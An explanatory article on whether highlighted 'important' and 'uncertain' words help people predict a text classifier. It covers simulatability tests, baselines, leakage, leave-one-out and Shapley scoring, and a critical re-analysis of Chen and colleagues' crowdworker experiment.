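# Do Highlighted Words Help People Predict a Text Classifier? Important Words and Uncertain Words Compared

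## What it means to predict a text classifier's output

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, an email filter sorts messages into spam and not spam, and a sentiment classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, give this example of an input: "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." The classifier labeled it "positive", though most readers would probably have chosen "negative".

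The classifier gives each class a probability, and the label is the class with the highest one. The probabilities add up to 100%, and the highest is the classifier's confidence. For example, if the classifier gives 60% to positive and 40% to negative, the label is "positive" and the confidence is 60%. Whether predictions made with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time is a separate question, called calibration.

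### Highlighted words

Neither the label nor the confidence explains why the classifier chose that label. The usual remedy is to show the text again with a few words highlighted, often in darker shades for words that counted more. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) describes a review that praises Steve Martin as one of the funniest men alive and then complains that none of this shows in the film. A neural network classified this negative review as positive. The highlighted words, including "funniest" and "hilarious", make the mistake easy to understand, because the classifier counted praise for the actor as praise for the film. The same technique can also rank the words that counted against the label, and "disappointment" came near the top.

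One text yields two lists of words, which Chen, Du and Ji (2022) call "important words" and "uncertain words" in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*. Important words are those that most supported the label, and uncertain words are those that most lowered the confidence. The second name is a little misleading, since uncertain words are not hedges like "maybe" and can be as definite as "disappointment". In the paper's opening example, a classifier labels a review positive with 69% confidence, and deleting "dreadful" and "hard" raises the confidence to 93%.

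Most highlighting shows only the important words, which supported the classifier's label. Chen and colleagues think readers also need to see the uncertain words, which lowered its confidence, and they compared the two kinds of highlighting in an experiment with people. Anyone who designs such a display also has to consider which kind helps more.

### Why prediction stands in for understanding

A reader can like an explanation, or find it convincing, without learning anything true about the classifier. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) criticized researchers for judging explanations on a "you'll know it when you see it" basis and proposed a set of tests instead. They argued that explanations are needed partly because nobody can list in advance every situation in which a complex system will fail. People who rely on such a system therefore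 need some grasp of how it behaves on inputs that nobody has tried. The direct way to check for that grasp is to give someone a new input and ask what the system will do with it. According to Hase and Bansal, if a person can predict a model's outputs on new inputs, that indicates that the person understands why the model produces them. The degree to which people can predict a model in this way is called its simulatability.

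*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) used a stricter sense of simulating a model, in which a person takes the input and the model's parameters and works through every calculation in a reasonable time. Nobody can do that with a modern language model. Even BERT, a small one, has about 109 million parameters in the version that Chen and colleagues used. In the looser sense, the person's answer only has to match the model's, however they arrived at it. This causes most of the problems with these tests, because a person can match the model's answer in several ways without knowing anything about the model.

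Predicting a system is also different from working well with it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals with explanations from a simulated AI that judged their fat content. Some explanations showed similar meals, and others listed ingredients. When participants had to predict the AI's decision, they scored 64% with either kind. In a second experiment, participants made the decision themselves with the AI's advice. When that advice was wrong, they still answered correctly 63% of the time with similar meals, against 48% with ingredient lists. Two kinds of explanation can therefore do equally well on a prediction test but differ in how much they help people make decisions. Prediction tests measure what people learn about a model when asked to attend to it, which is only part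 of an explanation's usefulness.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim described two prediction tasks. In forward simulation, a person sees an input, with or without an explanation, and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and its output, then says what they would change in the input to get a different output. Hase and Bansal made the second task easier to run in bulk by also showing participants a ready-made edit and asking them to predict the model's output for it. Their edited version of the one-line review reads "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." The English is odd because a program chose the substitutions. The correct answer is "positive", since the classifier's output did not change.

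In a counterfactual simulation question, the edit can be as small as one deleted word, and people can predict a change in the classifier's confidence instead of its label. An example is "Would the classifier be more confident without the word 'disappointment'?"

A full test usually begins with some practice. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, divide it into an introduction to the task, a learning phase in which the participant sees example texts with the model's outputs, and an evaluation phase with new texts and no outputs. The score from the evaluation phase is the simulation accuracy, the share of predictions that match the model:

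simulation accuracy = (number of predictions that match the model's output) ÷ (number of predictions)

This formula does not include the true label. The Steve Martin review is negative, but the correct prediction is "positive", so a participant who sensibly answers "negative" gets no credit. This goes against habit, and experimenters take some care to address it. Nguyen included classifier errors in both the instructions and the test questions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, a study of question answering rather than classification, Hong and Roth (2026) called the model a "robot" and told participants to predict the robot's answer, whatever they believed.

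### What a score has to beat

A simulation accuracy of, say, 75% means very little alone. It needs at least three other numbers beside it.

The constant-answer baseline is the score of someone who gives the same answer to every question. If a classifier labels most of the test texts positive, someone can score well by answering "positive" every time without reading them. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing texts so that the model gave each label half the time. In their counterfactual test, they chose the edits so that the output had a 50% chance of staying the same, which also prevented participants from scoring well by always answering "no change".

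A reader can often predict a classifier's output by ignoring the explanation and judging the text, because classifiers and people are both mostly right and so often agree. The sentiment classifier in Hase and Bansal's study was right on about 81% of review excerpts. On a random sample, a participant who judged every review correctly would have matched it about 81% of the time while knowing nothing about it. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of texts that the classifier got right and wrong, which lowers that participant's score to 50%. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) instead chose a task that people are bad at, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Human accuracy on this task is around 60%, while their classifiers reached almost 90%.

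However, participants may score above 50% on a balanced set of right and wrong outputs without knowing anything about how the classifier behaves. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, ran simulation tests with language models in place of human participants. On several balanced datasets, the models scored above 70% when given only the task description and class names with the texts, and no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. Predicting the true label every time would have scored 50%, so the models must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, probably because some texts mislead both the models and the classifier. Human participants presumably share some of a classifier's mistakes too, so experimenters have to measure the score people get from the text alone rather than assume it is 50%.

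The third number, the no-explanation control, measures how well people predict the classifier's output without explanations. Participants get the same texts and questions, and in any learning phase they see the same examples and outputs, but no explanations. They can be a separate group or the same people at an earlier stage. Their score reflects anything they pick up from the text or the examples, as well as a lucky habit of answering "positive". Subtracting this score from the score with explanations gives the gain. Hong and Roth (2026) argue in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* that this difference gives a common scale for explanations as different as a list of influential words and a model's own written reasoning. A negative gain means that people predicted better without the explanations.

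Hong and Roth's "robot" study shows why a control condition matters. With explanations, 28 participants predicted yes-or-no answers with 63.4% accuracy, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they had already reached 61.4% without explanations. Their average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, so the explanations increased confidence much more than accuracy.

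### Leakage

Participants can outperform the control group simply because an explanation reveals the output. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem. If the text beside a review reads "the classifier chose positive because of the acting", everyone will predict "positive" without using the reason given. Highlighted words can leak the label in the same way. Once participants know that the coloured words supported the label, seeing "funniest" and "hilarious" highlighted tells them that the label is "positive". They may be no better at predicting the label of the next review.

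Poché and colleagues deliberately tested an extreme case. They replaced the class names with blank codes such as "Class_0", so that their language-model participants could not just solve the task, and then supplied an "explanation" that named the real class behind each code. This explanation beat every other one of its type that they tried, even though it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

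Leakage does not make an explanation bad. Hase and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people give away the answer about 85% of the time in one collection of commonsense questions, and about 97% of the time in another where the task is to judge how two sentences relate. It is hard to give a reason for something without revealing what the something is. The difficulty is one of measurement, and there are two main ways round it:

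- Keep the explained texts apart from the test texts. Hase and Bansal's forward test and the study by Arora and colleagues both show explanations during learning and withhold them at the moment of prediction, so any gain has to come from something the participant carried over. This is demanding, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants reported trouble remembering what they had learned.
- Adjust for leakage afterwards. Hase and colleagues check for each item whether the output can be guessed from the explanation alone, without the text. They work out the average gain separately for the items that leak and the items that do not, then take the mean of the two averages, so that a large pile of leaking items cannot dominate the result.

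An explanation is less likely to leak the answer in a counterfactual test, because the participant already knows the output for the original text and has to predict the output for an edited version. It still leaks the answer if it reveals how the edit will affect the output.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels 14 of 20 reviews "positive". One group of participants reads the plain reviews and predicts 70% of the classifier's outputs correctly on average. Another group sees the same reviews with highlighted words and averages 75%.

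Someone who answers "positive" every time, without reading any reviews, gets 14 out of 20 right, or 70%. The group without highlights did no better, so it has not shown that it can predict this classifier.

The group with highlights scored 75%, or 15 out of 20, which is five points, or one review, above the control group's 70%. Comparing the score with a coin flip instead would exaggerate the effect of the highlights to 25 points. With one participant in each group, a five-point gap would be noise, because luck alone typically moves a 20-question score by about ten points in either direction for someone with a 70% chance of getting each question right. With a hundred participants in each group, the gap is unlikely to be luck, but it could still come entirely from one review where the highlights made the answer obvious. Checking for this would require more reviews, since additional participants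 would see the same 20.

Suppose the classifier was right about 16 of the 20 reviews. A reader who ignored the highlights and named the true sentiment each time would score 80% and beat both groups. If participants saw highlights on the reviews they had to predict, the one extra correct answer may also be leakage from the highlights. To find out, the experimenter would have to remove the highlights and test the same people on new reviews.

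## How important words and uncertain words are found

Chen and colleagues used two existing explanation methods that rank the words of a text by how much each one supports the label. They took the important words from the top of the ranking and the uncertain words from the bottom. They did this for BERT and a similar language model, RoBERTa, on three tasks with two classes each: film reviews from the website IMDB (positive or negative), comments from Wikipedia (toxic or nontoxic) and tweets by US senators (Democratic or Republican). The classifiers were right on 91% to 97% of the test texts.

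The procedure has three steps:

1. Calibrate the classifier, so that its confidence roughly matches how often it is right.
2. Give every word in the text a contribution score.
3. Rank the words by score. The top few are the important words. The bottom few, if their scores are negative, are the uncertain words.

### Calibrating the confidence

Before a classifier outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score z for each class. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number T, the temperature, and then converts the results into probabilities in the usual way:

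probability of class c = exp(z_c ÷ T) ÷ (sum of exp(z_j ÷ T) over all classes j)

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together but never changes the label, because the class with the highest raw score still has the highest score after the division. Chen and colleagues searched for the best T between 0 and 10, in steps of 0.01, on texts they had set aside for this purpose. For BERT on IMDB they found T = 4.59, a large correction that lowers a confidence of 99% to 73%. All six temperatures (two models on three tasks) were above 1, so all six classifiers had been overconfident.

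To measure the improvement, they sorted the predictions into ten equal confidence bands and calculated the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, each weighted by the number of predictions in its band. For BERT on IMDB, this error fell from 8.45 to 2.85 percentage points. On the tweets, about 4 points of error remained for both models.

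Calibration matters here mainly because it leaves some uncertainty to explain. BERT was right on 91% of the IMDB reviews, so if overconfidence accounted for the whole 8.45 points, its average confidence before scaling was close to 100%. Hardly any review would have had enough uncertainty to need explaining. The choice of words depends less on the temperature, T. With two classes, leave-one-out, the simpler of the two scoring methods, ranks the words of a text in the same order at any temperature, because dividing the raw scores by T preserves the order of the probabilities it compares.

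### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out deletes one word, runs the classifier again and records how far the confidence falls:

S_i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Here x is the text and f is the probability the classifier gives to the class it predicted for the full text. A word's score is positive if deleting the word lowers that probability, which means the word supports the label, and negative if deleting it raises the probability.

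A toy sentiment classifier has weights for two words, +2.0 for "great" and −1.2 for "dreadful". It adds up the weights of the words in a text and converts the total, z, into a probability of "positive" with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). It has no bias, which would be a constant added to every total, so an empty text has a total of 0 and a probability of 0.50.

A text with both words has a total of 0.8, so the label is "positive" with a confidence of 0.69. Without "great", the total is −1.2 and the probability of "positive" drops to 0.23, so "great" is the important word, with a score of 0.69 − 0.23 = +0.46. Without "dreadful", the total is 2.0 and the probability rises to 0.88, so "dreadful" is the uncertain word, with a score of 0.69 − 0.88 = −0.19.

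Leave-one-out can understate the importance of words when several of them support the same prediction. Suppose a text contains two words with weights of +3.0 each. The confidence is 99.8%, and deleting either word lowers it only to 95%. Each word therefore scores less than +0.05, although together they raise the confidence from 50% to 99.8%.

### Sampling Shapley

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it jointly. For a text, the players are the words and the payoff is the confidence. The method adds a word to many different subsets of the other words and averages the changes, whereas leave-one-out only looks at the full text. A long text has far too many subsets to try, so sampling Shapley draws M of them at random:

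S_i = (1 ÷ M) × sum over m = 1 to M of [f(subset m with word i) − f(subset m)]

Chen and colleagues used M = 200. The toy text needs no sampling because each word can be added to only two subsets, the empty text and the other word.

- Adding "great" to the empty text raises the probability of "positive" from 0.50 to 0.88, a change of +0.38. Adding it to "dreadful" raises the probability from 0.23 to 0.69, a change of +0.46. The average is +0.42.
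- Adding "dreadful" to the empty text lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.23, a change of −0.27. Adding it to "great" lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.69, a change of −0.19. The average is −0.23.

| Word | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| great | +0.46 | +0.42 |
| dreadful | −0.19 | −0.23 |
| Sum | +0.27 | +0.19 |

The Shapley scores sum to 0.19, the change from 0.50 for the empty text to 0.69 for the full text. If someone builds up a text one word at a time, the changes from each word add up to the total change, whatever the order. Shapley values average each word's change over all the orders, so they add up to the same total, apart from sampling error when the method uses only some of the subsets.

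The leave-one-out scores sum to 0.27, which has no particular meaning. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, describe leave-one-out as the special case of a Shapley value that uses only the largest subset, which contains all the other parts of the text. Shapley values also give more sensible scores to the two words with weights of +3.0, about +0.25 each.

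Sampling Shapley takes much more computing time than leave-one-out. The average IMDB review in the study has 231 words, so leave-one-out needs 232 runs of the classifier. Sampling Shapley, computed directly from the formula, needs two runs for each of 200 subsets per word, or about 92,000 runs.

### Two ends of one ranking

With two classes, the uncertain words for one label are exactly the important words for the other. The proof takes one line. Let p be the probability of "positive" and q the probability of "negative". Since p + q = 1 for every text, including a text with a word missing,

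q(x) − q(x without word i) = [1 − p(x)] − [1 − p(x without word i)] = −[p(x) − p(x without word i)]

A word's leave-one-out score for "negative" is therefore its score for "positive" with the sign reversed. The same is true of its Shapley value, because the sign reverses for every subset in the average. In the toy text, "dreadful" scores −0.19 for "positive" and +0.19 for "negative". The ranking of words for one label is thus the reverse of the ranking for the other.

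All three tasks that Chen and colleagues used have two classes. The important words support the classifier's label, and the uncertain words support the other label. An existing display that colours supporting words blue and opposing words red already shows both, as long as it includes enough of the ranking. The new part of the proposal is the interpretation that the opposing words explain why the confidence is not higher.

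The identity fails with three or more classes, because a word that counts against the predicted class can favour any of several others. Suppose a news classifier gives an article 50% for sport, 30% for politics and 20% for business. The table shows what happens when someone deletes one of two words:

| Text | Sport | Politics | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Without "minister" | 60% | 10% | 30% |
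| Without "shares" | 60% | 35% | 5% |

"Minister" and "shares" both score −0.10 for sport, so they rank equally as uncertain words. But "minister" supports politics (+0.20) and counts against business (−0.10), while "shares" supports business (+0.15) and counts slightly against politics (−0.05). A single list of uncertain words mixes the evidence for these two classes. A reader would need a separate ranking for each class to see which is the serious rival and why.

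### What happens when the words are removed

Chen and colleagues checked the method automatically on 1,000 random test texts from each dataset. They deleted the ten most uncertain words from each film review, or the five most uncertain from each Wikipedia comment or tweet, and measured how confidence changed. They reported the average change separately for each band of original confidence, which is sensible because a prediction that starts at 98% can barely rise. Confidence rose with both scoring methods, and overall it rose more with sampling Shapley.

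This evidence is weaker than it looks. Leave-one-out selects a word because deleting it raises the confidence, so the check is partly circular. It could still have failed, because words that each lower the confidence individually may not lower it as a group. But the study reports no comparison with deleting the same number of random words, and the deletions are sizeable. They remove about 4% of the average review (ten words) and about 15% of the average tweet (five words).

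RoBERTa labeled a review of a John Wayne western "positive" with a confidence of only 0.51. The review begins "Not the best of the Lone Star series" and later mentions "good performances". Deleting two uncertain words raised the confidence to 0.86. In this example, the uncertain words do explain the model's low confidence, which came from the review's mix of praise and criticism.

In another example, RoBERTa labeled a Wikipedia comment that begins "You are so full of shit" as "nontoxic" with a confidence of 0.71. Deleting two uncertain words raised the confidence to 0.94. The label is surely wrong, so the words that had lowered the confidence were evidence for the correct label. When the classifier is wrong, uncertain words may be the best evidence in the text rather than noise.

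Chen and colleagues also looked for words that recur in the explanations, using local mutual information, a statistic that is high when a word appears often in the explanations for one label and rarely in those for the other. With RoBERTa on IMDB, "great" was an important word for "positive" and an uncertain word for "negative", and "bad" was the reverse. They took this as a sign that conflicting words may confuse the classifier. They may be right, but with two classes the pattern follows from the identity above and would appear in any classifier that had learned to associate "great" with positive reviews and "bad" with negative ones.

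The study also found that negations such as "no" and "not" stood out among the uncertain words but not among the important ones. It suggested that classifiers may not use negations to make predictions, even though negations make the predictions less certain. This is hard to accept, because in a two-class task a "no" that lowers the confidence in "positive" raises the confidence in "negative" by the same amount. In the study's longer word lists, "no" is also among the top ten important words for "negative" with the same model and scoring method, and BERT's list for that label includes "not" and "nothing". Negations probably stood out only among the uncertain words because more strongly negative words, such as "worst" and "boring", usually rank above them as important words for "negative".

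### Conflicting evidence and missing evidence

A classifier can have low confidence because the text contains words that strongly support different classes, or because it contains no words that strongly support any class. Uncertain words can explain only the first case.

Sharma and Bilgic (2016), in *Evidence-based uncertainty sampling for active learning*, made this distinction precise for simple classifiers. For each of the two classes, they multiply together the evidence that the input's features provide. When the two products are about equal, the classifier is uncertain, either because the evidence conflicts (both products are large) or because there is too little of it (both are small).

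The toy classifier can produce both kinds of low confidence. In the text with "great" and "dreadful", the evidence is 7.4 for "positive" (e^2.0) and 3.3 for "negative" (e^1.2), which gives odds of 2.2 to 1 and a confidence of 0.69. If the classifier's vocabulary also included "decent", with a weight of +0.8, a text containing only that word would have the same odds and confidence. But it would have no uncertain words, because deleting "decent" would lower the confidence to 0.50. The list of uncertain words would be empty, so it would not show a reader that the confidence is low because the text contains little evidence.

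With two classes, changing the measure of uncertainty does not help separate the mixed review from the empty one. Besides the top probability, researchers often use the margin between the top two probabilities, or entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. Sharma and Bilgic point out that all three measures rank texts in the same order when there are only two classes.

Sharma and Bilgic studied active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people should label next so that a classifier learns quickly. Across eight datasets, uncertain examples with conflicting evidence worked much better than uncertain examples with insufficient evidence. Someone who wants to improve a classifier would therefore want to know which kind of evidence makes an example uncertain.

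Word highlighting has trouble showing evidence that consists of a word's absence. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) describes an experiment with another scoring method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the classifier's output back through the network to the input words. The texts in one class contained the name "John". In the other class, a random word such as "today" replaced a name, so only the absence of "John" marked this class. A classifier can learn this task perfectly, but the method can only score words that are present. For the class without "John", the scores were flatter on average, with slight peaks at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. Leave-one-out has the same limitation because it can only delete words that are in the text.

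### What deletion does to the text

Both scoring methods run the classifier on texts with missing words, and sampling Shapley often removes a large part of the text. Classifiers are trained on ordinary writing, so they can behave strangely on fragments.

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) scored words by a faster approximation of the leave-one-out definition. They repeatedly deleted the lowest-scoring word from the input for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. The words that remained could be strange. One model answered questions about a passage on the inventor Nikola Tesla. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to the single word "did", yet the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

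When people saw shortened questions of this kind, their score on the reading task fell from about 81 to 32 out of 100. They also found these questions hardly more sensible than questions with words deleted at random. The models had kept their answers and most of their confidence even though the shortened questions no longer made sense.

This matters for uncertain words because Feng and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring words first. In another of their examples, the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" and the passage described both teams' arrangements. The lowest-scoring word was "Broncos". Deleting it slightly raised the model's probability for the start of its answer, from 0.90 to 0.92, so by this measure "Broncos" is an uncertain word that lowered the model's confidence. Yet without it nobody could tell which team the question was about.

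Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence on inputs unlike the training data. Temperature scaling may not fix it, because Chen and colleagues learned their temperatures from whole texts. If a deletion raises the confidence to 93%, the classifier may not be right on 93% of reviews with similar deletions. Deleting two words from a long review is a much smaller change than reducing a question to "did", though, and in the clearest examples the chosen words make obvious sense. Chen and colleagues mention replacing the words with synonyms instead, but note that this can create adversarial examples, which are small edits that happen to make a model's prediction wrong.

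### Methods that score uncertainty directly

Most researchers who explain uncertainty instead compute a number for it first, then ask which parts of the input raise or lower that number. In *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025) give a simple version for models that predict a quantity, such as a price. They add a second output to the network for the variance of its prediction and apply standard explanation methods to that output. For classifiers with two classes, they suggest entropy as the number to explain.

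With both words present, the toy text has an entropy of 0.89 bits. Deleting "dreadful" lowers it to 0.53, as expected. Surprisingly, deleting "great" also lowers it, to 0.78, because the classifier is then 77% confident in "negative". By leave-one-out, both words therefore add to the uncertainty. That is a fair description of a conflict between two words, but the list of uncertain words shows only one of them. By Shapley values, however, "great" lowers the entropy by 0.18 bits and "dreadful" raises it by 0.07. For the text that contains only "decent", neither method finds a word that adds to the entropy, so neither shows that evidence is missing.

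Another approach is to compare several versions of the same model. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) ran a model many times with random parts switched off, computed contribution scores for each run, and took the variance of each feature's score as its contribution to the uncertainty. A feature therefore ranks highly if its score varies a lot between runs, whether or not it supports the prediction. They dispute the assumption that uncertain features must count against the prediction. Their example is a model that predicts house prices largely from size. If a house is far larger than any in the training data, its size drives the prediction and also makes the prediction unreliable. A rare slang word could have the same two effects in a text classifier. Chen and colleagues' method would list that word as important without showing that it was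 also a reason for doubt.

Variance across runs mixes the model's uncertainty with any randomness in the explanation method. Schiller and colleagues tested this approach on wine data and images of handwritten digits, not on text. On the wine data, when they recalculated Shapley values by sampling for the same input, the feature rankings were almost uncorrelated (a rank correlation of about 0.01). With three methods that do not rely on sampling, the correlation was above 0.96.

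In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) applied direct scoring to language models that classify the answers to multiple-choice medical questions. Their classifiers can assign probability to a group of answers without dividing it among those answers. For example, a classifier might give 0.1 to answer B, 0.1 to answer C and 0.8 to "B or C". The probability of C is then between 0.1 and 0.9, and the width of that range, 0.8, is the measure of uncertainty. The method scores each word or piece of a word by its influence on the width.

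Unlike Chen and colleagues, they compared their top-ranked words with random ones. On 100 questions for each of two models, blanking out the top-ranked word changed the width, on a scale from 0 to 1, by about 0.04 more than blanking out a random word did. The effect is small but clearly above zero. A more serious weakness is that width, the number the method explains, was a worse guide to the models' errors than low confidence. Given one wrong and one right answer, width picked out the wrong one 63% of the time for the first model and 60% for the second, compared with 68% and 67% for confidence. Even a rough explanation of a better measure of uncertainty may therefore be more useful than a good explanation of width.

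Lee and colleagues clarify phrases instead of deleting words. Their method looks for ambiguous phrases in a request to a language model and measures how much the entropy of the answers falls when someone clarifies each one. In "The man in the suit walked into the bank", the man may be a customer or a robber, and the bank may be a financial institution or the side of a river. Each clarified version is still normal English, and the user learns which phrase to rewrite. But words can conflict without being ambiguous. "Great" and "dreadful" are both clear, and clarifying them would not settle what a mixed review means.

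Only one of these recent methods gives missing evidence a display of its own, and it works on images. Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, start from a network that outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of a bare probability. They compute the lack of evidence, which they call vacuity, as

vacuity = number of classes ÷ (total evidence + number of classes)

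and the probability of a class as (its evidence + 1) ÷ (total evidence + number of classes). With two classes, evidence of 68 and 30 gives a probability of 0.69 and a vacuity of 0.02. Evidence of 1.2 and 0 also gives a probability of 0.69, but the vacuity is 0.63. One heat map then marks the regions of the image that contribute to vacuity, and a second marks the regions where evidence for different classes conflicts. A text version would need a classifier trained to output evidence in this way, whereas the method of Chen and colleagues works on any classifier that reports probabilities.

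## The experiment that compared important words with uncertain words

Deleting words and rerunning the classifier shows how those words affect its confidence, but not whether seeing them helps people understand the classifier. To test this, Chen and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for small payments. The workers made two kinds of prediction about the classifiers, gave two ratings and said which kind of explanation they preferred.

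### Texts and workers

Chen and colleagues drew 30 random test texts from each of three datasets (film reviews, Wikipedia comments and senators' tweets) for each of two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. In each text, they highlighted two or three important words and two or three uncertain words. Each set was much smaller than the five or ten words deleted in the automatic check.

Five workers assessed each explanation, and each earned $0.30 for answering five questions about it. This gives 30 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 900 sets of answers, matching the total Chen and colleagues report, and cost about $270. They collected no personal information and do not report how many different people took part. Because some of the Wikipedia comments are abusive, they got approval from an ethics board before showing the comments to workers.

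### The five questions

For each explanation, a worker answered these questions:

1. **Which label did the model predict?** The worker saw the text with the important words in blue and guessed the label.
2. **How much sense do the highlighted words make?** The worker now knew the label and rated the important words from 1 to 5.
3. **Would deleting the highlighted words raise the model's confidence further, or not?** The worker saw the text with the uncertain words in green, together with the model's prediction and its confidence.
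4. **How much could deleting these words change the confidence?** The worker rated the uncertain words from 1 to 3.
5. **Which type of explanation gives a better understanding of the prediction?** The worker chose between the explanations with important words and those with uncertain words.

The comparison between important and uncertain words rests on two different tasks. In question 1, a forward simulation, workers used important words to guess the classifier's label. In question 3, a counterfactual simulation, they already knew the classifier's confidence and only had to say whether it would go up without the uncertain words. Nobody did either task with the other kind of word.

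One of the paper's examples, a tweet that begins "happy national day, taiwan", shows the difference. It praises Taiwan's commitment to democracy and market economics, and RoBERTa labeled it "Republican" with a confidence of 0.85. A worker answering question 1 would choose between "Democratic" and "Republican", and the correct answer would be "Republican" whichever party the senator belonged to. A worker answering question 3 would already know the model's label and confidence. The correct answer would be "yes", because deleting the two uncertain words raised the confidence to 0.94.

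Each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%. Chen and colleagues don't describe a learning phase in which workers could study the classifier beforehand, and every prediction came with highlighted words.

### Results

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. "Important" means question 1 and "uncertain" means question 3. The last row, which is not in the paper, is the simple average of the six rows above it.

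| Classifier and task | Leave-one-out: important | Leave-one-out: uncertain | Shapley: important | Shapley: uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 63.3 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 87.5 |
| BERT, Wikipedia comments | 60.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| BERT, senators' tweets | 66.7 | 83.3 | 82.5 | 75.0 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 66.7 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa, Wikipedia comments | 80.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 86.7 |
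| RoBERTa, senators' tweets | 63.3 | 60.0 | 75.0 | 65.0 |
| Average | 66.7 | 80.6 | 78.6 | 81.8 |

Workers scored higher with uncertain words in 9 of the 12 pairs. The lead averaged 14 points for words selected with leave-one-out but only 3 points for words selected with sampling Shapley.

Almost all of this narrowing comes from the important words. Switching from leave-one-out to Shapley raised the average score by 12 points on the label question and by only about 1 point on the confidence question. The largest change was for BERT on Wikipedia comments, where the label score rose from 60% to 86.7%. The size of the lead therefore depends heavily on how well the important words are chosen, and most of the lead disappears with Shapley, the scoring method that Chen and colleagues found better.

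All three exceptions are on the senators' tweets. With Shapley, uncertain words led by about 9 points on average across the film reviews and Wikipedia comments but trailed by about 9 points on the tweets. The overall lead of 3 points combines these opposite results.

The lists of recurring words suggest a reason. In film reviews labeled "positive", a reader can easily see why deleting typical uncertain words such as "bad" and "no" would make the model more confident. When BERT labeled a tweet "Democratic", the typical uncertain words included "the", "a" and "is", which few people would expect to affect the model's confidence. Tweets average 34 words, far fewer than reviews, so they probably have less room for clear evidence on both sides, and the lowest-scoring words are often ones that mean little to a reader.

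Important words in the tweets were easier to interpret. They included "climate" and "health" for "Democratic" and "border" and "communist" for "Republican", although "the" and "this" were on the lists too.

The size of the lead also depended on the classifier. Averaged over both scoring methods and all three tasks, uncertain words led by 14 points for BERT and 3 points for RoBERTa.

### How many answers each score rests on

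The 900 sets of answers are only enough for five workers to have assessed one scoring method's explanation of each text. Assessing both methods on every text would have produced 1,800. Chen and colleagues do not report how they divided the texts between the methods, but the division can be worked out from the percentages.

Each classifier and task had 150 sets of answers (30 texts with five workers each). For BERT on film reviews, the leave-one-out score of 63.33% equals 19/30, so the number of leave-one-out answers must be a multiple of 30. The Shapley score of 67.5% equals 27/40, so the number of Shapley answers must be a multiple of 40. Assuming the scores include every answer, only 30 for leave-one-out and 120 for Shapley add up to 150. The scores for BERT on tweets imply the same split, and all the other scores in the table are compatible with it.

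If the split was the same throughout, each leave-one-out score comes from 30 answers about just six texts, and each Shapley score from 120 answers about 24 texts. The percentages then convert to these numbers of correct answers:

| Scoring method | Important words | Uncertain words |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 120 of 180 (66.7%) | 145 of 180 (80.6%) |
| Shapley | 566 of 720 (78.6%) | 589 of 720 (81.8%) |
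| Both | 686 of 900 (76.2%) | 734 of 900 (81.6%) |

The 14-point lead therefore probably comes from only a fifth of the data. When every answer is counted equally, uncertain words led by about 5 points. Two of the twelve pairs, both for RoBERTa with leave-one-out, would differ by one correct answer (25 against 24 on the Wikipedia comments, and 18 against 19 on the tweets).

Because of the split, workers also saw the two scoring methods on different texts. Some of the 12-point improvement in guessing labels could be due to easier texts rather than better words, especially because there were only six leave-one-out texts per classifier and task.

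### Ratings and preferences

Workers rated the explanations 3.7 out of 5 on average for leave-one-out and 4.0 for Shapley. These ratings must come from question 2, which was about important words, because no other question used a five-point scale. Chen and colleagues present them as ratings of the explanations in general, and as further evidence that people find Shapley's choices easier to understand. The ratings fit the label scores, which were also higher with Shapley, but they don't cover uncertain words. Because the two kinds of word were not rated on a common scale, the ratings can't show which kind made more sense to people.

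Workers also judged that 72.6% of the uncertainty explanations identified words that largely limited the model's confidence. This figure presumably comes from question 4, though Chen and colleagues do not say which of the three ratings they counted as "largely". It measures the workers' opinion of the words. Running the classifier without those words would measure the effect of deleting them.

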